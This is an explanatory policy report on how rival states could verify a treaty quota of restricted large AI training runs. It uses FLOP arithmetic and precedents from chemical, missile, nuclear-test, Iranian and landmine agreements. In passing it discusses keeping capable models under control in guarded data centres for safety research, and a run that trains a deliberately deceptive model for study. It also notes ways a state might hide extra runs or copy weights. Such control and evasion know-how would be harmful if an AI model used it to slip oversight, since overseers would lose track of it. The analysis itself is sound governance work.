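# Verifying a Capped Quota of Restricted AI Training or Testing Runs

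## What a quota of restricted AI runs is and which agreements have been proposed

Under a quota of restricted AI runs, states ban the largest or most dangerous AI training and testing runs but let each party carry out a small, fixed number for stated purposes, such as safety research. No states have made such an agreement. The best-known proposals would ban runs above a certain size, require permission for them, or limit AI's abilities in some other way.

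A quota is harder to inspect than a complete ban, under which finding any large run proves a violation. With a quota, inspectors also have to work out whether each large run they find is one of the allowed ones and what its operators did with the result.

### Runs, operations and weights

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the process that sets these numbers. The computer feeds examples to the model, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to the latest one if something fails.

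Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks while its weights stay fixed. A testing run is inference, sometimes with a little extra training, done to learn what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody break into a power company's network. The same chips can do all of this work.

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. (The similar-looking "FLOP per second" measures how fast a chip works.) For an ordinary language model a rough formula gives the size of a training run:

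FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Engineers split text into word fragments called tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Inference takes roughly two, so a test of the same model would have to process ten trillion tokens to reach even 10^25 FLOP. Most safety tests are presumably far smaller. A FLOP limit is therefore much more likely to cover training than testing, and an agreement meant to restrict a dangerous kind of test would have to describe the test itself.

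Monitoring means collecting information, whether by satellite, on-site instruments or people. Verification means judging from that information whether a party has kept to the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do if they conclude that it has not. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, links an agreement's political chances to its verifiability, meaning how well the states involved can tell whether the others are complying. It concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, although some would first need large investments in new monitoring infrastructure.

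### Five things to check

Suppose two rival states sign an agreement under which any run above 10^25 FLOP counts as restricted. Each state may make four restricted runs a year, of at most 10^26 FLOP each, for safety testing and related research. Each declares its sites, chips, planned runs and completed runs. At the end of the year, one state (the host state) declares four runs, and the other (the inspecting state) checks the declaration. The inspecting state needs to confirm that the number of declared runs is right, that each run stayed within the maximum size and served its permitted purpose, that the host state has handled the resulting models as agreed, and that no undeclared runs took place.

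The number of runs used under a quota depends on what counts as one run. The host state could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, start a second run from the final weights of the first, and then start a third from the final weights of the second. Counted separately, each run is within the limit, but the final model has had 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem. The draft agreement defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and large searches for good training settings. It also sets the ceiling for training added to an existing model at one-tenth of the ceiling for a new one. The definitions do not settle whether several additions to the same model count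 together.

Measuring the size of a run also raises problems. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers, or faster but less precisely with shorter ones, and a state might argue that an operation on shorter numbers should count for less. The same draft addresses this by using either the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A harder problem is that a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, in about two years a run just under 10^25 FLOP, which nobody has to count, will produce a model as capable as one from a 10^26 FLOP run today. The parties would soon need a way to revise the limits.

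The purpose of a training run leaves fewer physical traces than its size. A run that trains a deliberately deceptive model for researchers to study could use the same chips for the same number of days as a run that trains a commercial product. The two runs would differ in their data, their code and the intentions of the people involved.

How the model is handled later matters because it still exists after the run ends. At two bytes per weight, the 500-billion-weight model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A host state could honestly carry out a run for safety testing, then deploy the model or train it further a year later. Scher and colleagues argue for halting training early partly because, once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm in use, governments have to control inference as well as training, and controls on inference are more invasive.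 A quota may also require those controls, since it is meant to let a few such models exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of AI comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The division is useful, but the tasks overlap under a quota. The statement "the host state made four runs" is true only if the four declared runs took place and no others did, and an undeclared run can take place in the same building and on the same chips, in the weeks between declared runs.

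### Why counting chips does not settle the matter

Suppose now that the host state has one declared site, with computing capacity equal to 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues put one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 10^15 is a convenient rounding. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that a run achieves 40% of the theoretical speed. The site then performs

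100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

and a full-size run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Working without a break, the site could fit about twelve such runs into a year. The same arithmetic for smaller sites gives the following.

| H100-equivalents | Days for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Complete runs of that size in a year | Days for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
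| 100,000 | 29 | 12 | 3 |
| 32,000 | 90 | 4 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 0 | 289 |

Four full-size runs occupy the large site for about 116 days a year. The other 249 days are enough for eight more runs of the same size, or for more than eighty that barely cross the 10^25 threshold. An inspector who has correctly counted every chip at the site still cannot tell whether the host state used those days for forbidden training or for answering customers' questions.

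The parties could try to enforce the quota by capping the number of chips each state has. A state with 32,000 H100-equivalents has just enough capacity for its four runs. But it would have to give up every other use of those chips to use its full quota, and a leading AI power seems unlikely to agree to that. A chip count does provide an upper bound on how much computation a state could have done. A state that really has only 1,000 H100-equivalents cannot have completed a full-size run within the year, although it could have made one small restricted run in about nine and a half months.

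Counting the days also doesn't determine the size of a run. If the host state's engineers reach 50% of theoretical speed instead of the assumed 40%, a 29-day run on the same chips performs 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, 25% over the limit. The inspecting state therefore needs some evidence about the computation itself.

### What the proposals limit

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. They argue that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction if companies keep developing it with present methods. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and above 10^23 FLOP where the run adds training to an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques from an approved list.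 Smaller runs are unrestricted. These limits are severe enough that they would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. The two-state example starts restricting runs at a threshold ten times higher than MIRI's outright ban.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how approval would work. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP begins, the state reports it to a new international agency, hands over all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can give notice that it needs longer. During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints, including the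 final model, and can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

The article also lets the agency's fifteen-member Executive Council authorise, by a two-thirds vote, carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out may allow runs larger than 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. This is close to a quota, because it names purposes and requires permission, but the MIRI draft does not contain a quota, because it sets no number of runs and no maximum size for a run that has received an exception. Drafters could add those two figures to the clause without much redrafting. The agency would know how many large runs it had authorised, because it would have voted on the carve-outs, but it would still have to find out whether anyone had made others.

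The two versions differ on who inspects, which for rivals may matter more than the thresholds. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are initially the only members of the Executive Council. Each can veto decisions of the technical body beneath it, and each also pursues its own verification in parallel. Inspectors start with continuous physical access to the chips, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents may exist only in monitored facilities. The council approves challenge inspections (inspections one party demands at a site it suspects), and its proactive decisions need consensus, so the wording of the governance article would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a simple majority of the fifteen members approve one. But its agency shares information about declared runs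 only if it concludes that a run broke the treaty, so a suspicious state would have to accept a good deal without seeing the evidence.

MIRI's staff present all their numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement does not currently exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a quite different plan. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the mechanism. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move almost all of them into data centres that each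 side lets the other audit. Monitoring equipment, which developers would need one or two years to get ready, then shows both sides what the chips are doing. According to *Executive summary*, an outside digest, the plan begins with a temporary pause on all new training runs, and training resumes only after long negotiations.

When it does resume, the limit is on what the models can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the most capable humans. This differs from a cap in FLOP, because engineers can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts but can measure a model's capability only by testing it once it exists. The blog gives no number of runs per state and no maximum size in FLOP. The licences it mentions are for chip buyers and data centres, and it describes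 no permit for individual runs.

Plan A has numerical caps, but the ones its commentators report apply to hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a cap-and-trade scheme for computing power in which each state regulates its own companies and the other states verify. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a passage in which countries limit the growth of computing and robot production to a factor of four a year, with an American cap of five billion H100-equivalents for 2032. At 40% utilisation, that much hardware working together would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 50 seconds, so such a cap cannot substitute for a quota on runs.

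*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for the two states to agree on what to prohibit, although it goes into great detail on making all use of computing power visible to governments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the same feature more favorably, with each side first seeing all the research and then discussing which parts are frightening enough to stop. That order may well be sensible for a plan that runs over fifteen years. A quota cannot work that way, because the number, size and purposes of the runs are the content of the agreement, and the parties have to settle them before there is anything to verify.

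The two plans differ on whether anyone should make large runs at all during a slowdown. MIRI doubts that early, highly capable AI systems would solve the problem of making AI safe, or that people could reliably control them while they tried. The AI Futures Project's plan relies heavily on controlling such systems and having them do this work. Companies would keep training more capable models, hold them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and use them for safety research. Astral Codex Ten adds that a complete freeze is also dangerous, because arms-control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades and hidden projects gain on everyone else the longer the freeze lasts. A quota is a compromise between these positions. Its value depends on whether a handful of runs can teach researchers enough to justify the added difficulty of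 distinguishing permitted runs from forbidden ones, and neither side has offered much evidence on that question.

The newest of the three texts, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), examines how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that another country could check. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western authors, wrote it for the Safe AI Forum. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, treat the three as complementary, and consider how the two countries could research verification tools that both would trust. The abstract does not mention a threshold, a number of runs or a body that would license them. A quota is still best expressed in checkable claims, such as "We made four runs this year, none above 10^26 FLOP", rather than goals that nobody can inspect, such as "We will use large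 training runs responsibly". Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The US and Chinese governments are discussing something much more modest, a channel for urgent messages about incidents involving AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create it when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That day, the two sides still had to settle the channel's details, which the Brazilian magazine Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, expected them to do within days.

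The new element from Shenzhen concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Such a commitment governs how armed forces use finished models, but does not limit how many models a country trains or how large they are.

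The two leaders disagreed on general rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit. None of these reports mentions an agreed limit on training runs, or a right for either country to inspect the other's data centres. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

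An incident channel is somewhat like a declaration, since one government tells the other something about its AI systems that it might have preferred to keep private. But the message comes after something has gone wrong, while a quota needs regular reports of planned runs even when nothing has. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September agreement, expected the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several layers of contact, including technical channels between expert bodies on evaluating AI systems, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also identified a practical obstacle in China, where responsibility for AI is spread over at least eight ministries, agencies and services, and no body is clearly empowered to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Each side would need someone to receive the other's declarations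 and answer questions about its own country's runs, and it is not yet clear who would do this for China.

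## Treaties that allowed a capped amount of something banned for stated purposes

States have several times banned a kind of weapon but allowed a small amount of it for purposes they thought useful. Chemists need a little nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, and deminers need live mines to practise on. Treaty drafters had to settle questions that a quota on AI runs would also raise, such as how to express the cap, what to report and when, and what to do about a small excess.

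### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances, such as sarin and VX, that states have made or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives declarations and sends inspectors.

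The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make and keep otherwise banned Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for defence against chemical weapons. The state must be able to justify the types and quantities for those purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether by making them, taking them from old weapons stocks or receiving them from abroad.

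The first ceiling stops a state from building up a stock over several years, and the second stops it from using up a tonne and making another in the same year. The four-run example in the previous section has only the second kind of ceiling. A state that complied with it for ten years could own forty models, each trained with up to 10^26 FLOP, unless the agreement also limited how many it could keep.

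Most production must take place at one plant, called the single small-scale facility. The state may not set up its reaction vessels for continuous operation. No vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Inspectors check these limits on their first visit and need only a tape measure.

The rules make exceptions for smaller producers. One further facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Others may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmacy. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes do not have to declare the work or admit inspectors under these rules. More than ten thousand such laboratories would be needed to produce a tonne in a year, so exempting them presumably added little risk. A FLOP threshold works on the same principle, but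 while 100 g of sarin is no more dangerous today than it was in 1997, a fixed amount of compute can train a more capable model as training methods improve.

A state that plans a new single small-scale facility sends the OPCW its exact location, a technical description, diagrams and an equipment inventory at least 180 days before operations begin. It gives the same notice of planned changes. After that it files two declarations a year. The forecast is due at least 90 days before the year starts, and gives the quantity of each chemical that the state expects to produce and the purpose. The account is due within 90 days after the year ends. For each chemical it lists:

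- the quantity produced, the method and the precursors (ingredients) used
- the quantity consumed at the facility and what for
- what the facility received from or shipped to others in the country, with recipient and purpose
- the most it stored at any time in the year, and what remained at the end

An inspector can check whether what the plant had on 1 January, plus what it made and received, minus what it used and shipped, matches what is in the storeroom on 31 December.

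A state may send a Schedule 1 chemical abroad only to another party to the Convention, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. Both states must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, which lets it compare the two notices. The 30-day rule caused problems for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories use in tiny amounts for medical diagnosis. A state may now ship up to 5 milligrams for that purpose if it gives notice by the time of the transfer. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates this change to 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the Convention took effect.

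Every declared Schedule 1 production facility is open to inspection, according to UK government guidance (2016). The annex requires both visits and instruments left on site. The frequency of visits depends on the risk from the chemicals, the plant and the work done there, with no set number. Before a new facility starts operating, the state and the OPCW must agree on detailed inspection procedures.

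At the single small-scale facility, inspectors verify that the state has declared its quantities correctly and, above all, that they total no more than a tonne. At the 10 kg facilities, they also verify that nobody has made an undeclared chemical or diverted a declared one, and that the quantities match what the stated purpose requires. They therefore judge purpose partly by amount, so a laboratory that declares antidote research but makes ten times what such research needs will have to explain why. This would be a weak test for AI, because inspectors could infer little about a run's purpose from its size.

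The list of chemicals has changed much less often than the procedures. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the parties first amended Schedule 1 in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. A note from the OPCW (2020) applied the existing declaration rules to the additions, so the parties did not have to renegotiate reporting. An AI agreement could similarly keep its thresholds separate from its procedures, but it would almost certainly need to make its first revision sooner than 22 years.

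The most serious known breaches of the Convention happened away from declared Schedule 1 plants. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin in 2017, more than three years after Syria had joined the Convention and declared its stocks. In 2018, attackers whom the British government identified as Russian officers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, when Schedule 1 did not yet list Novichok agents. The declarations and visits give good evidence about what happens at a declared plant but little about what a state does elsewhere.

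### Fifteen launchers for tests

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It let each country deploy up to 100 launchers in each of two areas. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Each country could have up to fifteen launchers for development and testing at agreed test ranges, and these did not count towards the deployment limits.

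The treaty gave neither country a right to inspect the other's ranges. Each monitored the other through its national technical means (its own satellites and other intelligence), promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it, and could raise doubts in a joint Standing Consultative Commission. The cap applied only to launchers, so a country could fire as many test missiles as it liked from its fifteen launchers. Counting launchers was fairly easy because they are fixed structures that a satellite can photograph repeatedly, whereas a training run leaves no such structure behind when it ends.

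Even so, the two countries had disputes about the test ranges. A State Department report in the record of a 1979 US Senate hearing describes two of them. The Soviet Union dismantled several excess test launchers in 1972, soon after signing the treaty. In 1974 the two sides brought into force *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems*. A party had to remove each above-ground launcher, break up the part of the pad that held it, and finish within three months of starting. It had to wait six months before covering the site with earth, presumably so that satellites had time to photograph it. It reported completed work twice a year.

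Soviet officials reported that they had followed the procedures, but American intelligence indicated that several launchers did not fully meet them. The launchers no longer worked, and the State Department thought reactivating them would have had no strategic significance. The United States still raised the matter as inaccurate reporting because it wanted later notifications to be exact. This seems a sensible precedent for a quota. If a host state declares a run of 10^26 FLOP and the evidence suggests 1.05 × 10^26, the extra 5% may be harmless, but the inspecting state has good reason to ask how the error arose.

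The other dispute concerned what counted as a test range. In 1972, according to a text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the American delegation listed the ranges it knew of and said that any new range would need prior agreement. The only Soviet range on the list was Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor denied the list. In October 1975, the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its test missiles came down. American analysts identified it as an ABM radar. Soviet officials said that a range with a radar had existed there when the treaty was signed. An older ABM radar did stand there, so the Americans could not easily call the new one a violation.

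The parties eventually agreed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were both existing ranges. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* defined a test range as any range with at least one ABM launcher, loaded or not, or one ABM radar placed there for testing. A country that opened a new range had to notify the other within 30 days after construction began. This was a large concession by the Americans, who had wanted to require consent beforehand.

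In the same statement, the parties agreed that where a range had both ABM and air-defence equipment, they would not test both at the same time, so that neither party could mistake one for the other. A host state could likewise keep other training off a declared site during a restricted run, although doing so at a 100,000-chip site would mean giving up a lot of paid work.

The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, as the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. His administration withdrew because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and the cap on test launchers was not a significant reason.

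### The same limit for weapons tests and peaceful explosions

The problem of purpose was more acute for nuclear explosions. Soviet engineers used them to put out burning gas wells and hollow out underground storage, and the United States had a similar programme. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each American or Soviet underground weapons test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement.

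That agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, set the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion. The limits matched because a device for digging a canal is hard to distinguish from a weapon, and setting one off can teach weapons designers something. With a higher limit for peaceful uses, either country could have tested larger weapons by calling them excavation charges. The treaty allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons for large projects, but only if the other country could identify each explosion and confirm that it was no larger than 150 kilotons. The other country could also send observers if the combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons.

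If inspectors cannot reliably tell a safety run from a commercial or military one, the maximum size of a restricted run should be one that the other side could accept even if the stated purpose were false. This is probably the most useful lesson from the treaties for setting that size.

Verifying the yield limit was harder than agreeing on it, because the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the explosion. For years American officials suspected Soviet tests of exceeding 150 kilotons, while many seismologists disagreed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The American scientists placed a cable in a hole close to the device, measured how quickly the shock wave crushed it, and calculated the yield from that speed.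 The two explosions also gave seismologists known yields for calibrating distant stations.

New protocols in June 1990 gave each country the right to make such measurements. For weapons tests, each country had to announce by 1 June whether it planned larger tests in the following year, and to give at least 200 days' notice of each one. If a test was planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site. Both treaties entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October, so the new system saw very little use. The earlier experiment may be the better model. Two rival states could jointly measure one ordinary training run in each country before signing any quota agreement.

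### Iran's centrifuge research

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is the closest precedent for a cap on research because it let Iran continue developing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, although most of the other parties wanted to slow that development. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used to make a bomb.

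EEAS's *Annex I*, the text published by the European Union's diplomatic service, allowed Iran 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, to produce enriched uranium at Natanz for ten years. Research on newer types had separate limits. With uranium, Iran could test only four types during those ten years:

| Centrifuge type | Limit on tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | One single machine and one linked group (a cascade) of up to 10 |
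| IR-5 | One single machine |
| IR-6 | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines only from eighteen months before the end of year ten |
| IR-8 | The same steps and the same date as for the IR-6 |

Iran could test at most two single centrifuges of each of seven named types by spinning them without uranium. It had to run all tests with uranium at one pilot plant in Natanz.

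The agreement also limited what the research left behind. A cascade splits uranium into an enriched stream and a depleted one. For the IR-6 and IR-8, Iran had to weld the pipework so that the two streams mixed again at the end. This let its engineers learn how well the machines worked without accumulating enriched uranium. The nearest AI equivalent would be to delete a model after a safety study and keep only the findings. This would be harder to verify than a weld, which an inspector can look at, because somebody could have copied the model before it was deleted.

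Iran filed a long-term research plan with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Each year the agency had to confirm that the nature, scope and scale of the work matched the plan. Inspectors could ask for access to the relevant Natanz buildings every day. Iran also declared the machines that made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and accepted monitoring of the tubes for 20 years. That gave the agency a second way to find out how many centrifuges Iran was making.

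Iran could still design new centrifuges on a computer without approval. Before building a prototype for mechanical tests, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, whose eight members were Iran, the six other countries and the European Union. Under EEAS's *Annex IV*, the commission met every three months, or within a week if a member asked. It normally decided by consensus, so any member could block a new prototype. The commission also vetted sales of nuclear equipment to Iran. The selling country had to name the buyer and state the intended use. A working group then had up to 30 working days to decide, and it recommended approval if no member objected in that time.

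If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared place, it first explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification, with no deadline for this stage. Once the agency requested access, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. If they could not, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. The Commission needed only five of its eight votes to give this advice, so Iran could not block it even with Chinese and Russian support.

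The whole procedure could take 24 days from the request. That delay is tolerable for uranium, which leaves particles that inspectors can often find long afterwards. In the AI example, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, most of a full-size run. Its operators could then copy the weights to a drive and erase everything else. An access rule for data centres would need to give inspectors access within days, or require the host state to preserve records and leave the equipment in place as soon as a request arrived.

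After President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018 (IAEA 2019), Iran seems to have respected the main limits for some time. In June 2019 Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2019), wrote that, according to an IAEA report, Natanz still had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. IRNA is not a neutral source, but other governments also had the IAEA report.

In September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would abandon the research limits. Later that month the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) listed a cascade of 20 IR-4 centrifuges, twice the permitted number, and reported that Iran had begun making rotor tubes with carbon fibre that inspectors had not kept under surveillance. In November the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2019), a Washington group that had opposed the agreement, compiled further breaches from the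 agency's reports, including a new place for testing centrifuges. The inspectors' figures were prompt and precise, but Iran had announced what it was doing, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the system would have caught secret research.

The larger damage came when monitoring stopped. Iran removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment in June 2022. By November 2024 the IAEA (2024) had gone more than three and a half years without the checks the agreement provided for. It wrote that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made and held, and that it would not be able to restore this knowledge. According to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, an AFP report carried by Arab News in November 2026, inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the war of June 2025, and the 2015 agreement is defunct. A gap in a data centre's records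 would do similar harm to a quota. If the instruments were off for two months, nobody could later be certain how many runs had taken place that year.

### Mines and cluster munitions kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 lets a state keep some anti-personnel mines to develop and teach techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 has a similar exception, which also covers work on countermeasures. Neither treaty sets a number, but a state may keep only the minimum "absolutely necessary" for these purposes, and it decides for itself how many that is. It reports its stock by 30 April each year. Under the mine treaty, the other parties can ask for clarification and vote to send a fact-finding mission, but there are no routine inspections.

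During the mine negotiations, several governments said they understood the minimum to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. Finland nevertheless declared about 16,000 before it left the treaty in 2026. Bangladesh's declared total has stayed near 12,000 for more than a decade, although live training should use mines up. Germany at first kept nearly 700 cluster munitions, which contained more than 60,000 bomblets. None of this proves bad faith, since an army may train with the same disarmed mines for years or never get round to destroying the surplus. But without a fixed number or a visit, the other parties can do little more than ask. An AI agreement that allowed "the runs necessary for safety research" would have the same weakness.

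### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Cap on the permitted activity | Purposes | Reports | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | One tonne held at any time; one tonne acquired per year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 180 days before a plant opens; forecast 90 days before the year; account within 90 days after it; transfers 30 days ahead | Visits and on-site instruments | Still in force; worst known breaches happened away from declared plants |
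| ABM Treaty | 15 launchers at test ranges | Development and testing | Dismantling twice a year; new ranges within 30 days of construction starting | Satellites and other national intelligence | Parties settled small disputes; United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties | 150 kilotons per explosion | Weapons testing; engineering | For larger weapons tests, yearly plan by 1 June and 200 days' notice | Seismic stations; yield measurement on site | In force from 1990, when testing was nearly over |
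| 2015 Iran deal | Numbers for each centrifuge type | Research on enrichment | Long-term plan, which the IAEA compared with the work each year | Daily access at Natanz; up to 24 days elsewhere | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019; agreement defunct |
| Mine and cluster munition treaties | Minimum the state considers necessary | Training, detection, clearance | Yearly, by 30 April | No routine inspection | Some large stocks have hardly shrunk |

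### A reporting calendar for four runs

The following calendar for the four-run example is constructed from these precedents, and no government has proposed it. It draws mainly on Schedule 1, which has the most complete deadlines.

| Deadline | What the host state reports | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days before a site's first restricted run | Location, technical description and list of chips; the parties also agree inspection procedures before the run | Schedule 1 facilities |
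| 3 October of the year before | Annual plan: up to four runs, with site, purpose, planned FLOP and expected dates | Schedule 1 forecast |
| 30 days before each run | Exact start, number of chips, planned FLOP, summary of data and code, purpose | Schedule 1 transfer notice |
| The day the run ends | Notice of completion, with a cryptographic commitment to the final weights | No precedent |
| 30 days after the run ends | Completion report: FLOP performed, interruptions, checkpoints kept, location of the weights, people with access | Period borrowed from the ABM rule on new ranges |
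| 30 days before the weights move to another site or country | Matching notices from sender and recipient | Schedule 1 transfer notice, extended to moves within a country |
| 31 March of the year after | Yearly account: every restricted run, all other use of the chips, and every model from a restricted run that still exists | Schedule 1 account |

A cryptographic commitment is a short code computed from a file, in this case the model's weights. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it will not match if the host state later shows inspectors a different model.

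Suppose a run starts on 1 March and takes 29 days. The other side learns of it from the annual plan the previous October, receives the detailed notice by 30 January, and has the completion report by the end of April. If the parties copied Schedule 1 without the two extra reports, they would first see what had happened in the following March's account, a year after the run ended. That delay may be acceptable for a chemical in a locked store, but it is too long for a model that its owners could use the next day.

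*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that IAEA nuclear inspectors use. For the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemises its material, the equivalent would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low at present because no central body has the power to demand such a list. This objection matters less here, since a quota agreement would have to give somebody that power anyway. Krawec also attributes much of the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing state reports, inspectors' own data and outside information, and a calendar alone supplies only the state reports.

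With a list of chips, the inspecting state can check the yearly account by arithmetic. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. Four 29-day runs on all the chips use 11.6 million. The account would have to explain the other 24.9 million, at least under broad headings such as customer service, smaller training runs, repairs and idle time. An inspector who found three million chip-days missing would know that this was enough for a fifth run.

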